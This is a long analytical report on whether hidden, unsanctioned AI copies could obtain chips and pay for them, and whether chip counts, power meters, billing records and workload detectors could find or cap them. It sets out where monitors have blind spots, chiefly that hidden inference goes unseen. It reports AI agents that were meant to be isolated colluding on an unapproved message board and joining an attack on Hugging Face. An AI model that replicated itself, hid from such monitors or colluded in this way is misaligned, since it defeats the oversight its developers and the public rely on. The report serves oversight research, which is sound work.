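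Money may become the tighter constraint. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier and almost as much as in the whole of 2024. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. In 2025 the five companies could pay for their investments out of profits, but now all except Microsoft spend more than their operations bring in. Observer reports that some smaller buyers need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment.

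Epoch AI argues that spending on this scale cannot keep multiplying unless AI transforms the economy. OpenAI has increased its computing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock has grown. Once the leading developers use most of the world's supply, their computing can grow no faster than the world's. Fourfold growth would then require total capital spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending of $1 trillion is almost 1 per cent of the world's output. If it doubled every year from 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 per cent of present world output.

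The argument might not hold if an AI workforce produced enough to pay for its own expansion. Karnofsky expects this, and imagines copies earning money to buy more hardware. Understanding AI finds some early evidence for this view, as AI revenue has grown faster than investment over the past year. But revenue would have to keep multiplying for several years, from a much larger base, to support fourfold growth in computing.

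The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending on them stayed flat. Suppose that chipmakers have sold 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 55 million that year, and that spending then stays flat while chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Cumulative sales would reach about 170 million by the end of 2028 and 265 million by the end of 2029. The number of workers that the world's chips could host would rise by more than half in both years, even without better software.

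## Whether unsanctioned copies could find room beside paying customers

The worldwide ceilings assume that AI workers could use any chip. Most chips already do other work, so a covert population would have to find idle ones, outbid other customers or take capacity that belongs to someone else.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table compares each median with the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming chips take one quarter to install. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

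| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

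If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five developers had 51 per cent of them. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because Epoch AI has to estimate how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other uses.

The remaining 6 to 10 million H100e had other users. Epoch AI doesn't break these down fully, but it lists smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

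Developers use their own chips for research as well as for customers' requests. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. An unsanctioned copy inside one of these companies could therefore take computing from experiments as easily as from customers.

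### A shortage followed by some slack

Chips were scarce for most of 2026. Rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

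SemiAnalysis also helps customers find chips to rent, so it benefits from a busy market. But the largest buyers acted as though its account was right. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that its competitor xAI had been using, along with part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Developers also reportedly had to ration their computing power. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, blames the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel some products.

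Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its price for an H100 without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

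The market loosened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of the same reporting, quotes an executive who saw multi-year rents for some advanced chips fall by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent to buy.

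Broader measures fell less than these individual deals. The hourly price of a B200 without a long contract dropped 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, and tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 per cent over the month. Rents were still well above those of 2025. An index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* puts the B300 at $7.19 an hour, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier.

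Some of the slack arose because the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers started looking for American ones. Slack caused by the sudden loss of one group of customers may last only until others replace them.

It also matters how many chips a customer wants at once. Musk claims that rents are still rising for large, well-connected clusters and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk is selling this capacity, so he has reason to describe the market for large clusters as strong. But SpaceX's own prices support his claim about small blocks. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between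 $10 and $12. A covert population that needed 10,000 H100e would fit on 4,000 B300 chips, which is within the range where Musk says rents are falling.

### Idle chips and underused chips

A chip is idle, and could do other work, if nobody has rented it or if the customer who rented it has no job for it at the moment. A chip running at a small fraction of its peak speed usually has no room for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips ran at about 12 per cent of their peak speed, but this does not mean that 88 per cent of the fleet was free. Once long sessions fill a server's memory, as eleven do in Singh's example, the server cannot take another, even if its arithmetic units are mostly unused.

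Short sessions are a partial exception, because a fleet serving fewer users than usual can add them to its batches using almost no extra chip time. An AI workforce would mostly need long agent sessions, and batches have much less spare room for those.

Nobody publishes a count of idle chips, but there is evidence that some exist. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some startups seem to have committed to more servers than they can use. udn's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, which summarises the story in Chinese, says one of them is reselling capacity even though it earns tens of millions of dollars a month. A broker quoted in the summary expects AI companies to rent out their clusters whenever they are not training a new model.

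The same article also cites an interpretation from the news site TechCrunch that, because price indices had stayed fairly stable, the chips might be poorly distributed among companies rather than more than the world wants. But those indices draw mostly on smaller cloud companies, and the giants that own most of the chips could have more or less spare capacity than the indices suggest.

If even 1 per cent of the 31 million H100e running by about September 2026 were idle, those 310,000 H100e could host 4.5 million workers at the central ratio of 14.6 per H100e. With frontier agents, at one to six workers per H100e, they could host 300,000 to 1.9 million. But idle chips are scattered among many owners, and customers may need them the next day.

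### Where covert copies could run

Covert copies could run on rented chips, on other people's chips without permission, or on the fleet of the developer that made the model.

Rented chips are the easiest case to analyze because they have a price. Whoever controls the copies, human or AI, would be one customer among many and would have to keep paying it.

Using other people's chips without permission avoids the rent, but a frontier model can't run on just any chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven H100s with fast links between them to run even one session. The five companies that own most of the world's AI chips have more staff and money for security than other owners do. Many smaller firms own the rest, and Liquid Compute, the startup behind the B300 index, tracks more than 200 data-centre companies.

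A developer's own fleet looks like the cheapest place for unsanctioned copies to run, because the model's weights are already there and the copies would have no rent to pay. One per cent of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e, enough for 250,000 workers at the central ratio or between 17,000 and 105,000 frontier workers. The developer's fleet is also the only place where the developer, which has the most reason to worry about the copies, controls what the hardware runs and when, even though a cloud company usually owns the chips.

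### What rented copies would cost

At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, 10,000 H100e cost $219 million a year. At the central ratio they could host about 146,000 workers, so each worker would cost $1,500 a year, or 51 cents for each hour of human-equivalent work. The table compares this with two prices from late 2026. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, so its price of $7.19 comes to $2.88 per H100e.

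| Price per H100e-hour | 10,000 H100e for a year | Cost of an hour's work at 14.6 workers per H100e | The same for frontier agents, at 1 to 6 per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $219 million | $0.51 | $1.25 to $7.50 |
| $2.88 (B300 index) | $252 million | $0.59 | $1.44 to $8.63 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, H100) | $394 million | $0.92 | $2.25 to $13.50 |

All of these costs are far below an engineer's pay of $50 to $100 an hour. At that rate, even the most expensive copies in the table would earn several times their rent, but customers who can buy AI from an ordinary supplier have no reason to pay that much. GPT-5's price of $1 to $10 for an hour's debugging is still above the cost of a GPT-5-sized worker, but the margin is much smaller.

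At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about 40 million tokens a day per H100e, a chip that costs $2.50 an hour produces tokens for $1.50 per million, while OpenAI charges $10 per million for GPT-5. A covert group with a model as good as GPT-5 could therefore undercut OpenAI and still make money, provided it could match OpenAI's efficiency and find buyers.

Work that openly available models can do sells for much less. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) puts the cost of renting chips to run such models at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. The cheapest suitable open model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. Covert copies would have to compete with suppliers of open models for routine work while paying the same rent for chips. To earn much more than their rent, they would need to do something that cheap models cannot,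 or make money dishonestly.

Conditions for unsanctioned copies got worse during most of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that chip rents rose over the year, while cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told him that the firms using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest. Lower rents in November would have helped the copies a little, but if rents fell because customers were spending less, they would also have found fewer buyers.

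The margin also determines how fast a covert population could grow. Suppose a group starts with one server of eight H100s, which costs $36 an hour at Nebius's October price, and spends all its revenue on the next month's rent. If its copies earn twice their rent, the group doubles its chips every month and reaches 10,000 in less than a year. If they earn only 10 per cent more than their rent, reaching 10,000 takes more than six years. Karnofsky's idea that copies could pay for their own expansion therefore depends on earnings well above cost, and competition tends to remove such margins.

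The rental market could slow even a profitable group. According to SemiAnalysis, most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year, and during the shortage they could demand larger upfront payments. If a provider wanted a fifth of the year's rent in advance, renting 10,000 H100e at $2.50 an hour each would require $44 million before the copies had earned anything. In early 2026, a group with the money might still have had to wait months for chips.

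### Whether AI systems could set up copies themselves

A person who had stolen a model could arrange all this as any other customer would. An AI acting alone would need to obtain money, get hold of its own weights, start a copy on new hardware and keep it running. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests built around these steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted.

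The models could start servers at cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. The institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the institute's self-replication tests. It added that such attempts were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and that the institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously.

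Much more capable models have appeared since these tests, so the results are more useful for showing which steps are hard than what current models can do. Models could already rent a server in 2025, so a lack of technical skill is a weak barrier to using rented chips. Identity checks were a stronger barrier, but they would not stop an AI that had human help, as the hidden copies in Karnofsky's scenario do. The tests also covered only single copies, and starting one copy on one server does not show that a system can earn $219 million a year.

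### Consumer graphics cards

Counts of AI chips in data centres leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also run language models. These cards are cheap to rent. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists one of them, the RTX 4090, at 1.92 yuan (about 29 US cents) an hour on a Chinese platform.

Consumer graphics cards have too little memory to run frontier-sized models well. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at half a byte per parameter, would fill 21 cards and leave almost no room for sessions. If the cards were in different homes, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn over the internet. At 50 milliseconds a step, each token would take about a second, so a single session would need more than nine days to produce 800,000 tokens, the low end of GPT-5's range for a day's software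 work. Running many sessions at once would raise total output, but each session would need memory that the cards do not have.

Putting the cards in one building would solve the delay, but it would create a small data centre with inferior chips. Professional cards are a better fit. Six of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, with 96 gigabytes each, could hold the same weights and a few sessions. Other customers want these cards too, and the rental price per card rose by about 65 per cent in 2026, according to figures reported by Asianet Newsable.

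Consumer cards add much more room for small models, because a model that fits on a single card needs no links to other cards. If developers can fit today's frontier abilities into models of that size, a large stock of hardware that nobody counts in H100e would become usable. Until then, these cards add little to the number of frontier-level workers.

### Scarcity and the size of the market

Heavy demand makes it harder for copies to use chips without permission. At Nebius's October price, 1,000 H100s bring in $108,000 a day. An owner with customers waiting loses that much each day the chips are used for something else, and so has a strong reason to find out why. A developer short of computing for its own experiments has a similar reason to look for missing capacity. When there are no customers for the chips, the owner loses little more than the cost of electricity.

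Heavy demand also creates a market in which copies renting chips would be one more unremarkable customer. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Sen, and the whole $219 million bill for 10,000 H100e equals about two days of those payments. Intermediaries make the market harder to see into, because a chip's owner may be several contracts away from its user. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes companies such as Ornn that pass spare capacity from smaller clouds to startups on short contracts, and SemiAnalysis has heard of customers who divide up their clusters and sublet them.

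A looser chip market would help covert copies in most respects. More chips would be idle, rents would be lower, and sellers would be less able to choose their customers. The spare capacity in November 2026 was mainly in small blocks, which are large enough for tens of thousands of workers. But if the market loosened because demand for AI collapsed, the copies would also earn less, and those that had to pay rent might not survive.

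Concentration of computing in a few companies would have the opposite effect. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's computing, increase it fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, and hold about 80 per cent within five years. Fewer chips would then be available to unknown customers, and a new customer wanting thousands of them would stand out more. The developers' own fleets would matter more as a place where unsanctioned copies might run.

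A fall in the compute needed per worker could outweigh all of this. If each worker needed a tenth as much compute, the same 146,000 workers would fit on 1,000 H100e, for about $22 million a year. That is an ordinary budget for a startup, so it would be hard to tell the copies from a startup by the size of the bill alone.

Much larger populations would still be easy to notice. Ten million workers at the central ratio would need about 685,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. At $2.50 an hour per H100e, they would cost $15 billion a year, as much as Anthropic agreed to pay for Colossus 1 and its share of Colossus 2 in a deal known across the industry.

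## Whether monitoring could detect a hidden population of copies

A covert population renting 10,000 H100e could pass for an ordinary customer, while one using 685,000 H100e would be among the world's largest users of AI chips. Between those sizes, the chance of detection depends on what observers count and how precisely they can do so.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case for compute monitoring. It argues that society could track and restrict compute because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs data centres full of specialised chips. It is excludable because a chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because a chip's specifications show how much calculation it can do. The supply chain also has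 several bottlenecks, which make chips easier to track. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can share them easily.

Somebody who knew the location of every AI chip in the world still wouldn't know what each one was running, and so could miss a hidden population of copies. A monitor can track the chips themselves, the buildings and power they need, the accounts that pay for them, or the work they do. Information closer to the work could reveal more about hidden copies, but fewer people have access to it.

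### Chip sales and location

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, and customs authorities record what crosses their borders. Outside analysts have to estimate totals from company revenue. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate each country's share.

These totals are too rough to reveal a hidden population unless it is enormous. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to its estimates of who owns the world's chips. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. At the central ratio of 14.6 workers per H100e, that error is equivalent to almost 15 million AI workers.

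Smuggling gives a better idea of how many chips can be hidden in practice. The United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the smuggled total reached 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power, enough for 9.6 million workers at the central ratio.

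Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. By analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of the diverted chips had been discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled, and gave 700,000.

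The two results agree, which is some reassurance, but both depend on guesses about activity that nobody observed. They are also not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method and some of its inputs.

Both large and small smuggling cases have come to light. In the largest, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The smallest involved a college student with six older chips, equivalent to about 2 H100e. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Many of the chips in these cases had therefore already reached their buyers.

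Inventory checks can reveal smaller losses than national statistics can. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, enough for 1.6 million AI workers. Epoch AI doesn't assume that all of them went to China.

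Trade statistics show a gap of similar size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

Export authorities don't know where smuggled chips are, but the new owners do, and they presumably put the chips to ordinary use. The evidence shows that hardware for millions of AI workers can go missing from official records, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it for a covert population. If hidden copies run on chips that never leave their registered data centre, counts of chip sales and locations will not change.

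### Buildings and power

A large group of chips needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Utilities know how much power a site draws, and analysts can study satellite images and planning documents. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods. Most of the world's chips are also outside the large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

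Governments have mostly focused on very large sites. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed, enough to run 740,000 AI workers at the central ratio.

A hidden population of copies is harder to find inside an existing site than in a secret building. One per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 17,000 H100e, which would draw about 19 megawatts (MW), as much as 15,000 American homes. A separate site drawing that much power would need a substantial grid connection or its own generators. But OpenAI's total was 1,900 MW, a figure it seems to round to the nearest 100 MW, so the true number could be up to 50 MW higher or lower, a margin larger than the 19 MW the copies would draw.

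Converting power to chips adds further uncertainty, partly because Epoch AI is not sure whether OpenAI's power figure covers only computing equipment or the whole building. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from OpenAI's spending. It describes the two results as virtually identical, which is fair for an estimate of the whole fleet, but the difference between them is six times the size of the hypothetical hidden group.

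| Quantity | H100e | Workers at 14.6 per H100e | Compared with the hidden group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden group using 1% of OpenAI's fleet | 17,000 | 250,000 | 1 |
| Possible rounding of OpenAI's power figure, in either direction | 46,000 | 670,000 | 3 times |
| Difference between the power and spending estimates | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 6 times |
| Width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet | 934,000 | 14 million | 54 times |
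| Error corrected in the world total in April 2026 | 1 million | 15 million | 57 times |

If the hidden copies took over chips that were already busy, OpenAI's fleet would have the same number of chips and draw roughly the same power as before, so even a perfect outside count of the fleet would not reveal the copies.

Frequent power readings can reveal some of what a data centre's chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second, drawing a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply and developed a method that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings.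 It raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run.

This method is meant to detect hidden training, but an AI workforce does inference. In the simulation, a secret training run replaces inference, which is the permitted work. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving each batch.

The hidden group in the OpenAI example, with 1 per cent of the computing load, would also be smaller than any job in the simulation. The simulated site's main job accounts for 90 per cent of its peak load, and eight smaller training jobs account for about 1.25 per cent each. The detector has to disregard these smaller jobs, which are present whether or not the main job is permitted.

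### Cloud accounts and billing

Cloud companies know which customer rented which chips, for how long and at what price. Their records cover even a single server of eight H100s, which could host about 117 workers at the central ratio, but they don't show whether those workers are authorised. A small covert population would appear as a paying customer, and the company would have no reason to investigate unless something about the account looked wrong.

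Know-your-customer schemes, under which companies verify who their customers are, could make these records more useful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American computing power without such a scheme or something similar. Knowing a customer's name would help to trace copies after an incident, but would not by itself show what the customer was running.

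*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers how much an outsider could detect without the cloud companies' records. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation, and rated twelve kinds of evidence that an AI system might be operating outside human control. Unexpected copying across computer systems would be highly informative, but they rate the feasibility of detecting it as low unless the investigator has a regulator's access to private data, in which case they rate it as high. They also suggest looking for unusual bills and purchases of computing power.

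Bollinger and colleagues rate network traffic to the few cloud companies that run leading models as the most promising infrastructure signal. An agent that relies on one of these models has to contact the company for every step of its reasoning. But the companies that can observe this traffic are not the organisations that currently monitor AI for signs of lost control. Bollinger and colleagues also warn that outsiders can observe less when a system runs on local hardware. Their ratings are expert judgements, and when they published them in June 2026 there was no confirmed real-world case to test them against.

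Bills are less informative when the copies run inside the company that developed the model. An unexplained extra charge of $163 million, 1 per cent of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, would be hard to overlook. But OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, and copies running on chips it had already paid for might add nothing to the bill. The company would be more likely to notice that an experiment was running late or that its servers could handle fewer customers than expected.

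### Workloads

The chips' operator is best placed to find a small group of copies, because it can compare what its machines are running with what someone has authorised. This could expose even a single unauthorised session, but only if the records are complete, someone checks them, and the copies cannot alter them.

That last condition is hard to guarantee inside an AI company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that an internal research system, unlike a public chatbot, might be able to run code on the company's servers and change systems that are in use. Regulators may also have no reason to ask about such a system. Under one US federal framework that the paper reviews, they can request a company's code and model weights, but they get no signal to do so when a system is used only inside the company.

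Several research groups have tested whether someone who does not trust the operator could tell what a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide, including temperature, memory use and power. Its method requires hardware that prevents the operator from falsifying the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, so an inspector could own the measuring equipment.

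Both of those studies taught a classifier to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the software only recordings of permitted work: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The software raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. This avoids the need to predict every kind of forbidden work, but it depends on good recordings. Kimpson found that flawed recordings sometimes caused constant alarms, which an inspector would notice, and sometimes made the software miss hidden training without any warning. Testing the software with known training exposed some, but not all, of these silent failures.

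| Study | Evidence | Undisguised training | False alarms | Most difficult disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.9% detected | 3.06% of other work | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings on one H200 | 94 to 100% detected (95% interval) | Overall accuracy of 97% | 48 to 88% detected (95% interval), or at least 98% with an added rule |
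| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 | 100% of recordings flagged | One alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 1% of five-minute recordings | 27% of five-minute recordings flagged, but 87% of runs caught within a day |

Disguising training also slowed it, by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against their meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

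These error rates are impressive for a single chip, but they would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. Suppose a test for covert copies were as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's test for training, and an inspector applied it once to every chip in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. Counting each H100e as one chip, the test would correctly flag about 17,000 chips in the hidden group and wrongly flag 53,000 others, so about three in four alarms would be false. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but not if certain legitimate jobs always looked suspicious.

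Continuously monitoring many chips would also produce many false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

An inspector could find a group of covert copies without checking the whole fleet. If the copies occupied 1 per cent of the chips, 300 random checks with the same accuracy would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and would raise about nine false alarms. For a group occupying 1,000 H100e, or about 15,000 workers, the inspector would need more than 5,000 checks for the same chance and would have to investigate about 160 false alarms. Random checks are still far more sensitive than outside estimates of the fleet's size.

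A larger problem is that none of these studies tested for hidden inference. They were designed for possible agreements that would restrict training but allow inference, and Kimpson's monitor treats reading and writing text as normal. A covert copy of a language model does the same kind of calculation as an authorised one, so its power use might look normal too. The low error rates for detecting training are therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would find a covert copy.

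Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. It needs such detailed measurements that programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run, which rules out constant use. Even a faster version could not show whether someone had authorised a particular session. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue that the precision of a chip's arithmetic cannot reliably distinguish training from inference, because developers have also trained large models with low-precision numbers.

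### Accounting for every chip

Another approach is to account for all the authorised work and see whether any computing is left over. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that issues a receipt for each job. An operator could combine the receipts to show what its chips had not been doing, a method known as compute accounting:

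**undeclared work = work the chips could have done − declared work − work lost to idle time**

This could cover inference as well as training, so it suits the search for hidden copies better than the tests that look for training. Its weakness is that hidden copies would show up as a small difference between large numbers. If auditors knew the capacity of a fleet like OpenAI's only to within 5 per cent, they could miss copies using 87,000 H100e, enough for 1.3 million workers. They would need to be accurate to 1 per cent to notice 17,000 H100e, and to about 0.06 per cent to notice 1,000.

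General assumptions about efficiency are far too inaccurate. Epoch AI estimated the utilisation of OpenAI's inference chips at 5 to 30 per cent, a sixfold difference. The auditors would need detailed measurements from the machines themselves. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to predict a job's best possible utilisation and the power it should draw.

Baker and colleagues combine compute accounting with other checks in a plan for verifying international agreements. Inspectors would confirm that declared work was what the operator claimed, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. The plan has six layers: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It is meant for activities that use thousands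 of chips for several months, so it could cover a group of 17,000 H100e unless the group ran only for a weekend.

They think operators will probably be able to defeat the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, and they work well against secrets that many employees share. These methods would be less useful if an AI system had started the copies by itself, because employees might not know about them.

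### Real cases and detection times

Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, in which somebody uses another person's machines to earn digital currency, is an older form of covert computing that researchers have learned to recognise from physical signals. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2023 system that detects mining from the magnetic fields around graphics chips, and Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study that used hardware performance counters. Mining is a useful precedent for stolen computing time, but it is easier to detect than hidden copies because its calculations differ from those of a language model and stand out on a server that should be running one.

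METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from inside AI companies. It concludes that AI agents at leading developers could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without needing any hidden hardware. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

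The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

At Li and Bye's implied ratio of 0.4 to 2 frontier agents per H100e, all 1,200 agents would have needed 600 to 3,000 H100e. This is less than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had authorised the test, so a count of chips, power or rented hours would have shown nothing wrong. Kimpson's monitor recognised hidden training in a median of three seconds, but it would not have helped because the agents were doing inference, as they were supposed to. To discover the attack, someone had to examine what the agents were doing with their access to other computers.

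## Whether monitoring could limit the number of copies

Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, but it couldn't switch off another company's agents. A limit on the number of copies needs a rule that sets the number, a way to measure whether somebody has exceeded it, and a person or organisation able to switch chips off. Most proposals include only one or two of these.

### What each instrument would cap

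A government could make owners register any group of chips above a certain size. Registration would tell a regulator where to inspect, and it would limit the size of cluster that an owner could lawfully leave unregistered. But a registered data centre could still run as many copies as its chips allow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would allow groups of more than 16 H100e only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, so it restricts training but not most inference.

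A ban on large training runs could even increase the number of copies, because developers could use their training chips for inference. If all the world's AI chips did inference, instead of half, the ceiling would double. Scher and colleagues accept that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive measures.

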